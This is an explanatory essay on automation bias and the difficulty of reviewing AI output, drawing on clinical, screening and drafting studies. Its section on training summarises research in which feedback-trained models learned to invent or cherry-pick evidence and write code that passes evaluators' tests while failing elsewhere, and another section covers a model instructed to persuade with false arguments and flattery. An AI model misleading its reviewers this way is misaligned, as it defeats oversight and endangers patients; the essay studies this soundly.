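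In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors even more opportunity to learn. They presented 105 doctors with 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. In fact, the drug worked equally well for both groups: 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

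The doctors treated 89% of the patients labeled sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both. Following the labels was reasonable at first, since the doctors had nothing else to go on, but they should have stopped trusting them as the results came in.

Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received feedback and money. Each puzzle had a definite answer, so the feedback exposed each error directly. Much clinical feedback is less conclusive. One patient's recovery is very weak evidence of whether a label is right, and a doctor who withholds a drug from patients labelled "insensitive" to it sees fewer of the recoveries that would discredit the label.

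### How far seniority helps

A study in Swedish primary care allows a closer look at experience, because participants made diagnoses both with and without advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 pictures of children's eardrums to 259 people. Most were trainee GPs or medical students, and 33 were qualified GPs. Participants classified each picture as a normal eardrum, an acute infection or fluid in the middle ear. They then saw the same pictures in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities from an invented AI. For three pictures, these probabilities favoured the wrong diagnosis.

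Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. On the three pictures with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%, and every level of experience was affected:

| Clinical experience | Without advice | With wrong advice | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

The most experienced doctors scored highest in both rounds, but they lost at least as many points as anyone else. They stayed ahead in the second round because they had started higher. As a proportion, though, students lost more: about half of the answers they had got right alone, compared with about a third for the most senior doctors. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often, which is true when the loss is measured as a proportion. With only three pictures, one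 unusual eardrum could change the whole comparison.

Some of these changes would have happened without any AI. On these three pictures, 174 of the 322 answers that were right at first became wrong after the wrong advice. But 44 of the 455 answers that were wrong at first became right, even though the AI favoured a wrong diagnosis. People sometimes change their minds when they look again, so in an experiment that shows everyone the same pictures twice, a few of the changes attributed to the AI will be due to the second look alone.

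Some evidence also suggests that experts resist wrong advice for reasons beyond their greater skill at the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without an AI that raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. Because the two groups did equally well without the AI, a difference in ability is a less likely explanation for the result. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

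The most dramatic contrast between trainees and trained clinicians rests on only ten decisions. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that highlights signs of autism in a child's medical records and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training were right 0% of the time, compared with 66.67% for those who had finished training. The 21 clinicians made 42 decisions with the software, and the published percentages fit together only if trainees were right in none of four such cases and trained clinicians in four of six. The trained clinicians did slightly worse when the suggestion was right (56.25%), which suggests that chance has a large effect on these figures.

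*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each participant looked for abnormalities in three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, first alone and then with a real AI's heatmap and diagnosis. The AI's feedback improved accuracy except when the feedback was wrong, and it did not help the students on examinations that contained an abnormality. Choudhury and colleagues' study adds little evidence about seniority, because only nine of their participants were doctors.

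Seniority therefore seems to help, mostly because senior clinicians are already better at the task. None of these studies suggests that an organisation can rely on seniority as a safeguard, and the groups of senior clinicians were often very small.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Clinicians do not always follow AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 skin lesions from images. For each lesion, the dermatologists set a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", then saw a simulated AI's rating next to their own and could move the slider again. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions.

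When dermatologists were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept the correct answer 85.6% of the time (487 of 569 cases). When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384). With the AI's advice, their accuracy rose by about one point, to 65%, while the AI alone was right on 79% of the lesions.

More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less, whether it was right or wrong, which fits Langer and colleagues' signal-detection account. Still, dermatologists with more than five years of experience gained no more from the AI than those with less.

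These results are very different from those of the eardrum study, where more than half of the initially correct answers became wrong after wrong advice. The two groups had almost the same accuracy without help, but they weren't necessarily equally skilled, because the eardrum task had three options and the skin task only two. The dermatologists were also specialists, and they saw the advice immediately after giving each answer, while it was still on the screen. The Swedish participants answered all 21 questions before they saw any advice. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has tested their effects separately.

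The scoring probably makes the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any final rating between 41 and 60 as incorrect, so a dermatologist who raised their rating of a malignant lesion from 20 to 55 had taken the AI's advice seriously but did not count as having switched. The participants were also unpaid volunteers who answered a mass email to members of a German professional association, and those who didn't respond may use AI differently.

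Under-reliance also occurs with language models. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its answers contained no planted errors, yet the doctors gained almost nothing from a model that far outperformed them on this task.

### A screening trial with the AI's real errors

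The strongest evidence for AI support comes from a trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

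The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read each mammogram scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read each one scored as high risk. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the total reading work fell by 44%.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not come with more false alarms. The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 82 in the group screened with AI and 93 in the group screened without it. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with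 anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to rule out a 20% increase and narrowly did so.

Interval cancers include cancers that the radiologists missed. If relying too much on the AI had made radiologists miss many cancers they would otherwise have found, without helping them find others, the number of interval cancers should have risen noticeably.

The improvement in detection is harder to interpret. Sánchez gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the sizes of the two groups. Together they imply that AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the remaining additional cancers would presumably have surfaced later, and finding them early may have helped, but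 others might never have caused harm. Detecting either kind raises measured sensitivity. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also compared two complete procedures, so it can't isolate the effect of an AI's marks on a single radiologist. A Korean study comes closer because it took place in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists there detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and recalled about the same number of women for further tests. The review advises against averaging the Korean and Swedish results because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

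Breast screening has also detected more cancers with AI in everyday use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, while false positives fell. Neither programme assigned women to AI at random, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

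Colonoscopy is another case. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which software that flags possible growths during the procedure raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But Sánchez also cites a study of how doctors performed without such software after they had started using it routinely. Their detection rate was 22.4%, compared with 28.4% before the software was introduced. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the drop could have other causes, but it would be expected from Bainbridge's argument about fading skills. A trial that measures only how doctors perform with the software would miss such a drop.

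### Why the results do not conflict

An experiment with planted errors measures the harm when the AI is wrong. A trial in a working clinic measures the net effect at the AI's real error rate. Let p be the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, G the number of points that clinicians gain from it when it is right, and L the number they lose when it is wrong. Compared with working alone, their accuracy changes by

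(1 − p) × G − p × L

In the eardrum study, correct advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16. The AI was wrong on 14% of the pictures, so the net gain was about 11 points. In the dermatology study, correct advice raised accuracy by 3 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7. The AI was wrong on 21% of lesions, so the net gain was about 1 point. The dermatologists would have done worse with the AI than without it if it had been wrong more than 30% of the time. This threshold is the gain from correct advice divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from wrong advice. For the eardrum participants, it is 50%.

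This formula compares the clinician using AI with the clinician alone, so it doesn't show whether the clinician improves on the AI. The ratio f/(q+f) tests that. In both studies, the simulated AI alone would have scored higher than the people using it, with 86% versus 75% for eardrums and 79% versus 65% for skin lesions.

The same arithmetic shows how radiologists can miss far more of the cancers that an AI leaves unmarked and still find more cancers overall. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 74 of 100 cancers, and an AI marks 90 of them. If the missing marks lower detection by 32 points, as they did in the Nottingham study, the radiologist misses about 3 more of the 10 unmarked cancers. If the marks raise detection by 11 points on the other 90, the radiologist finds about 10 more of those. The total is then about 81, close to the Swedish figure. The figures of 90 and 11 are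 invented, so the example is not evidence about the Swedish software, but it shows that the two findings are compatible. The higher total also conceals the 3 or so patients whose cancer the radiologist would have found without the AI.

Combining L from an experiment with a small p does not give a reliable forecast, because people may check the AI's advice differently in a clinic. Researchers plant many errors because rare ones would take too long to study. If the AI in the 2023 mammography experiment had been wrong on 1% of cases, each radiologist would have had to read about 1,200 mammograms to encounter 12 errors. Participants who encounter an error every few cases may become suspicious and check more, so the harm per error could be greater in a clinic where errors are rare. But participants could also check less than they would at work, because carelessness in an experiment doesn't harm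 patients.

Experiments also remove most of the ways clinicians normally settle a doubt. A dermatologist who is unsure about a lesion can question the patient or take a biopsy, but Küper and colleagues' participants could only move a slider. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations of clinical AI often fail to capture when it is useful to clinicians, and that researchers should look beyond trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task.

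High error rates also occur outside experiments, however. Rainey and colleagues' AI performed well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations they used, which came from a hospital in Australia. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that scored 0.63 in an independent evaluation, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital that adopts screening software because of the Swedish trial assumes the software will make errors about as rarely on its own patients as it did in Sweden.

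## Why errors in AI-written drafts are hard to see

A dermatologist who reviews an AI's rating of a skin lesion judges one claim. An AI-drafted letter or report makes many claims, and a reviewer who approves it approves all of them.

Suppose a reply to a patient contains 20 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong claims and never makes a correct one wrong cuts the error rate per claim to 0.4%, but 7.7% of replies still go out with an error. Checking every claim for 20 seconds would take nearly seven minutes, which can be longer than writing the reply from scratch. A busy reviewer will therefore look up only the claims that seem doubtful.

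This shortcut fails if wrong claims look as credible as right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. A trainee's letter may be vague where the trainee is unsure, but a language model can state a wrong dose as confidently as a right one.

Omissions are even harder to see, because they leave nothing on the page to look up. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this by asking whether there was any chance she was pregnant.

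A reviewer could confirm every word of that draft and still miss the problem. Checking a letter is harder than checking a label such as "benign" or "malignant", where the reviewer already knows the alternatives. The reviewer of a letter has to think of the missing question unprompted, after reading a draft that already offers an explanation. Thinking of that question is much of the work of writing the reply, so Bainbridge's argument applies fully here.

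### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In a 2025 experiment, Joshua Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians catch such errors. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-written replies to simulated patient messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the drafts. One draft had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

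In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. On average, about 67% missed the error in a draft, so roughly 22% to 32% must have edited the reply but left the error in. An approval log would record those replies as edited.

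Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy and 75% safe to use. These ratings are weak evidence that the drafts were safe, because a physician who has missed an error doesn't know it was there.

The results don't show that more physicians missed the two emergencies the drafts overlooked than missed the typo, which was visible on the page. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis, but if at least 13 missed each error and the average was about 13, the miss rates for the other three errors must have been almost the same. With four drafts and 20 physicians, a small difference could easily go undetected. Still, the typo shows that physicians can also miss errors that aren't omissions.

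Every physician worked from drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis while writing their own reply. It also cannot show which part of the review failed. Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps that studies often merge: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting the result change the decision. A physician who sent the advice about stomach viruses may never have thought of diabetes, or may have thought of it and dismissed it, and the final reply would look the same in both cases.

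Biro and colleagues suggest several causes, including fatigue and a tendency to stop looking for other diagnoses once a plausible one is on the screen. They also suggest that attention faded because most drafts were sound. This seems less likely in a session of only 18 messages, more than a fifth of which were faulty. It could matter more at work, where a physician may see hundreds of good drafts between bad ones.

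### What clinicians do with drafts at work

In an earlier study, published in 2024, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham had six radiation oncologists judge GPT-4's replies to messages from 100 invented cancer patients. The oncologists found that 58% of the replies were acceptable without editing and that 7% would have been unsafe if sent unedited. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would include 70 unsafe ones, and if physicians caught only a third of them, as in Biro's experiment, about 47 would still be unsafe when sent. This is only an illustration, since the two studies used different doctors and different kinds of error, and newer models may well produce fewer unsafe drafts.

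The same study offers some evidence that a draft shapes what the reviewer writes. According to Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, physicians' replies were longer and more alike when they wrote with AI assistance than when they wrote alone. Patients may welcome the extra explanation. But if several physicians start from the same draft, they may also miss the same errors and omissions, in which case a second reviewer who sees the draft adds less protection than one who reads the patient's message first.

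Clinicians deferred to drafts far less in live pilots than in Biro's simulation. Hu and colleagues describe one pilot in which clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, rising to 35.8% after nurses joined. Only 2.6% of the drafts were used with little or no editing. In another pilot, clinicians used 12%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4%. The software there also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

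These low rates of use are somewhat reassuring, because a clinician who ignores a draft can't be misled by its wording for long. However, clinicians discard drafts for many reasons, including tone and irrelevance, so a low rate of use doesn't show that they discard the drafts that contain errors. The few they keep may include a dangerous draft that reads well. The discarded drafts also took up clinicians' time. In a randomised pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading messages and no less time replying.

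### Answers where a clinician would ask

The nausea example reflects a wider pattern. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians wrote to patients of a large rural health system. A trained classifier sorted the content of each reply by type, and the table gives the share of replies that contained each type. The "adapted" models had extra training based on the kinds of content clinicians include.

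| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Unadapted models | Adapted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The unadapted models almost never asked about symptoms and nearly always gave an assessment. So the reviewer receives a draft that looks finished, and has to realise that the patient's message contains too little information to support the assessment. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that such drafts could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment.

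These figures come from three small models of about 8 billion parameters each, so they do not describe the best systems of late 2026. They may also overstate the difference between the models and clinicians. For two of the three sets of messages, the researchers paid clinicians to write replies under better conditions than a normal working day and gave them the list of content types as a guide. Clinicians answering messages between appointments may ask fewer questions.

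Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much editing the drafts would save by measuring how much each draft overlapped with the clinician's reply. They estimated that the best models would save about a quarter of the editing. Nobody edited these drafts, so the figure measures similarity and doesn't directly measure time saved. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, told Dartmouth that changing three-quarters of a draft may take longer than starting from scratch. He guessed that drafts would help substantially only once physicians had to edit less than 30% of a draft.

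When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it saved only 24%, so a quarter is not poor by comparison. Clinicians disagreed particularly often about whether to include a treatment plan or advice on what to do if symptoms got worse. Some told the researchers that such advice was not worth the burden it placed on patients. Reviewers can therefore disagree about whether leaving out a warning is a mistake or good judgment, which makes omissions hard to define as well as to notice. An organisation that wants to measure how often its reviewers catch omissions must first decide what a reply has to contain.

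### Doctors who correct their notes

AI note-taking software listens to a consultation and writes the medical record. The doctor reviewing the record can compare it with their own memory of the conversation, an advantage that someone answering a written message lacks.

Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025 and found 141 who used ambient AI software. Of these, 41% reported correcting nearly all of their notes, and 16% reported correcting 10% or fewer. Nearly a third said errors occurred often or always. Most considered the errors minor or moderate, but 14% described them as significant to critical.

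This is good evidence that clinicians don't sign whatever the software writes. It does not show how well they check, because doctors can report only the errors they noticed. Some of the corrections were probably to style, since more users corrected nearly all their notes than said errors were frequent.

A GP's memory is also an imperfect standard for checking notes. About two-thirds of these users saw more than 25 patients a day, and a GP who leaves the notes until the evening may remember the early consultations mainly through what the software wrote. Users found errors most common when several people were in the room (38%) or the patient had a complex history (35%), and these consultations are also hard to remember in detail. One GP complained that the software's notes "miss important bits". Another wrote that the software made every consultation look the same, so reviewing the notes became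 less meaningful.

### Edits that make good work worse

Reviewers can also damage a draft that was better than what they would have written. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers a professional task, such as revising a financial report or analysing an experiment. Some worked alone, and the others could use one of 13 language models. Experienced people from the same field marked the results out of 7.

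On tasks that involved analysis and writing, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. Merali also had the models do these tasks alone. Their marks rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, and the strongest models scored above 6. But the marks of people using AI stayed near 4.35, whichever model they had.

Merali concludes that people improved the work of weak models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, but lowered the quality of strong models' work towards their own level. The review formula also predicts that human review goes from helping to harming as a model improves.

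The result fits the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person alone. But it is limited evidence about editing, because participants worked with a chatbot and did not receive a finished answer to approve. Some may have described the task badly, or asked for help with only part of it, and so never seen an answer that would have earned a 6. Participants also earned a flat $15 for acceptable work, which rewarded speed, although a mark of 5 or more doubled their pay. The gap of more than 1.5 points includes everything lost between the model's best answer and the submitted one. To isolate the effect of editing, an experiment would have to give people the finished answer and compare it with what they hand in.

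### Longer answers and persuasive advisers

Physicians, GPs and consultants can draw on knowledge of their field. Other experiments have tested how much a reader can tell from the text alone.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers that language models had given to exam and trivia questions. Participants read each answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that it was correct. When they saw the models' ordinary explanations, they gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

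The models' internal probabilities did much better on the same measure, at 75% to 78%. These are the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible answer as it generates text, and readers normally don't see them. So the models contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their prose conveyed very little of it.

Participants trusted an answer most when it came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), less when the explanation was short (24 to 34 words), and least when there was none. But they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (54%) than with none (57%). Most of these participants lacked specialist knowledge, and a physician might make better use of a long explanation. Still, AI drafts tend to be long. In one study that Hu and colleagues review, AI replies to unhappy patients were about three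 times as long as the clinicians' replies.

A reviewer who uses the same tool every day might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an extreme case. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. For the first four conversations, the researchers told the model to argue for the right answer always, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student was unsure about. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

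In the fifth conversation, a model that had been right all four times before changed 95% of students' answers, and one that had been wrong all four times still changed 61%. Across all groups, average confidence on that last question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

Feedback did teach the students something, since they followed the unreliable model less often than the reliable one. When Jones and colleagues removed the feedback, this difference disappeared. Their summary of the experiments gives these rates at which people accepted the model's position:

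| Model's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

(The rates in the first experiment are higher, probably because it ended on a question that each student was unsure about. Later experiments ended on one they felt confident about.)

In the first experiment, the model's arguments for false claims were about as persuasive as its arguments for true ones. Across all the experiments, true claims were more persuasive only among people who were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

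The researchers explicitly allowed this model to lie, whereas an ordinary drafting tool has no instruction to mislead anyone. The students also scored about 49% on their own, no better than guessing, so they had little knowledge to help them resist being misled. The experiments therefore don't predict how often a physician will accept a bad draft. They do suggest that people learn little about a tool's reliability from long use if they don't find out how its answers turned out.

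### Training that selects for unnoticed errors

Wrong text can look right partly because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook some kinds of error, the training does nothing to discourage those errors.

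In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for each answer, and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the feedback training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

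The training made the outputs more convincing but barely more correct. The researchers tried two sources of ratings for the question-answering model: people's judgments of answers to similar questions, and general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. The table shows how often evaluators approved a wrong answer.

| Source of ratings | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
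| Judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

For programs, the approval rate for wrong outputs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The evaluators went from spotting more than half of the wrong answers to spotting about a third.

The outputs had changed in ways that made ordinary checks miss their errors. The question-answering model invented evidence or selected it misleadingly, and made consistent but untrue arguments. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Some passed every test the evaluator wrote but failed on other inputs.

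These models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than those of 2026. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. The experiment's design also partly determined the programming result. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because they had found that evaluators relied on simple tests. The experiment shows that this kind of training can make errors harder to notice, but not how much it has done so in current products.

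The mechanism also matters for models that really do improve. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of its drafts and a reviewer catches 60% of them, so 4% of drafts reach patients with errors. Training on reviewers' approval then halves the model's error rate to 5%, but removes only errors that the reviewer would have caught. The reviewer now catches errors in 1% of drafts and still misses them in 4%. The catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, although the reviewer is just as careful as before, and patients are no safer. These numbers are invented, and real training also removes errors that reviewers miss, particularly when developers can check answers against known solutions. But the example shows why a catch rate measured on last year's model may not apply to this year's.

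### Whether the model shows its doubts

A draft would be easier to review if its wording showed which claims were doubtful. To test whether readers respond to such wording, Steyvers and colleagues had AI models begin some answers with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" and others with "I am not sure". Readers' confidence closely followed the wording, whichever model wrote the answer.

In that experiment, the expressed confidence did not depend on the model's internal probability, so an answer could sound certain even when that probability was low. When the researchers kept only the judgments in which the two happened to match, readers were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. The internal probabilities therefore contained information readers could use, but the models' ordinary explanations had largely left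 it out.

Matching the model's wording to its internal probability gave participants better warning of doubtful answers, but it did not raise their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer themselves. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps a reviewer who can work out the right one or pass the question to someone who can.

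A letter with 20 claims would also need this kind of signal for each claim. A general notice that AI can make mistakes applies equally to all 20, and Blanchard and colleagues found only weak and mixed evidence that such notices change what people do. Drafting software can also remove doubt that a person expressed. One GP in Blease and colleagues' survey objected that the notes "don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice". If a doctor says that a rash is probably viral and the note records a viral rash, the next doctor to read it has no reason to reconsider the diagnosis.

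## What changes when the reviewer lacks knowledge of the field

The physicians who sent faulty drafts in Biro's experiment had the training to catch the errors they missed. Many approvers lack that training. A clinic's office manager may approve health advice for its website, and a shop owner may sign a lease that a chatbot drafted. These reviewers can read every word carefully and still be unable to tell whether the content is right.

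### Three kinds of competence

Reviewers rely on knowledge of the field to catch errors of substance, such as a drug the patient should not take or a statistical test that does not suit the data. They also need it to catch most omissions, because they have to know what belongs in a document to see that it is missing. Even experts find omissions harder to spot than false statements. In *EduPanel*, experts flagged 51% of the planted errors in which the AI reported something it should not have, but only 40% of those in which it failed to report something.

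A person's competence covers only their own field. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) summarises research showing that experts judge quickly and accurately by recognising patterns specific to the field where they learned them. A cardiologist checking a report on skin cancer has general medical training but lacks a dermatologist's years of looking at skin, and so is a layperson for some of the report's claims.

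A reviewer with AI literacy knows where to look for mistakes, starting with the sources, and may ask a model the same question twice because it can contradict itself. Some definitions of AI literacy are broader, and *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) cites a list of competencies for generative AI that includes judging whether its output is accurate. But a reviewer can know that chatbots sometimes get doses wrong without being able to identify a wrong dose, so it is better to treat AI literacy and domain competence separately.

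A reviewer also needs to know the approval procedure: which data the AI should have used, what the organisation allows the tool to do, what a signature certifies, and who can answer questions the reviewer can't. A reviewer who knows this can catch outputs that read well but should not go out, such as a report based on last year's figures or a contract that needs a second signature.

Some checks require none of this. Any careful reader can add up a column or notice that two pages give different dates.

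### One report, two reviewers

Suppose a company that runs care homes has tried giving ibuprofen to residents with joint pain. It asks an AI to write up the trial, and the AI's report recommends ibuprofen for every resident with joint pain. The report has six errors:

- The results table lists 18 residents who improved, 12 who stayed the same and 8 who got worse, and gives the total as 40.
- The summary says that the trial lasted three months, but a later page says eight weeks.
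- One of the journal articles it cites does not exist.
- It uses the interim results, although company rules require the final ones.
- It does not mention that people with severe heart failure should not take ibuprofen.
- It credits ibuprofen with the improvement, but staff started each resident on the drug during a bad flare-up. Flare-ups usually subside anyway, and the trial had no comparison group.

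The company's operations manager reviews the report first. The manager has no medical or scientific training, but knows the company's rules and knows that chatbots invent sources. A pharmacist from outside the company then reviews the same draft independently. The pharmacist understands clinical trials but has hardly used AI. If both are careful, the reviews might go like this:

| Error | What reveals it | Manager | Pharmacist |
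|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total | Adding up | Finds it | Finds it |
| Conflicting durations | Careful reading | Finds it | Finds it |
| Invented article | Looking it up, prompted by AI literacy | Finds it | May miss it |
| Interim results | Knowing the procedure | Finds it | Misses it |
| Missing contraindication | Knowing the drug | Misses it | Finds it |
| Invalid comparison | Knowing trial methods | Misses it | Finds it |

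The manager finds four of the six errors but misses the two most likely to harm residents. The pharmacist finds four or five, and may miss the invented article because of their expertise. If the article supposedly reports something the pharmacist already believes, there seems to be little reason to look it up.

Finding an error is also easier than correcting it. The manager can see that the numbers add up to 38, but needs the trial's records to find out whether the total is wrong or two residents are missing. If the manager deletes the invented article, the claim it was supposed to support remains, and the manager can't tell whether that claim is true. After four corrections, the report looks more trustworthy and the manager looks like an active reviewer in the approval log, but the recommendation is as dangerous as it was before.

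*DeepFact* (2026) tests how well specialists with PhD-level training verify AI-written research reports. It distinguishes errors in finding sources, such as an invented reference, from errors in interpreting the evidence or generalising from it too broadly. A lay reviewer can discover that a cited article does not exist, but has to understand an article to notice that the report has misread it.

Participants in Beck and colleagues' study likewise caught far more of the garbled figures than of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. But they missed nearly a fifth of the garbled figures, whereas the example assumes that both reviewers make every check they can.

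### Twenty professionals and a circular model

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 employees of a large technology company as they built a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The task came from a real hiring assessment, and the work looked finished long before it was correct. Five participants were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes and an AI agent that could plan, write and run code by itself.

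The data did not record who had left, as the instructions noted, so participants had to define a proxy for leaving and explain what a model built on it could and could not show. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it produced a circular model. For example, an agent might label everyone who works long evenings and attends few meetings as having left, then train a model to predict that label from evening work and meetings. The model would score over 90% because it reproduces the agent's own rule, and it would provide no information about why people leave.

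The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on how the participants rated their own experience, confidence and use of data-science skills. The experts included two product managers and a software engineer. Afterwards, participants answered five questions about what they had built, including what the model used to make its predictions and whether the model was circular. Two novices had built too little to score.

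| Result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which inputs the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Submitted models that were circular | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Recognised or knowingly avoided circularity | 2 | 0 |
| Average validity of the work | 59% | 50% |

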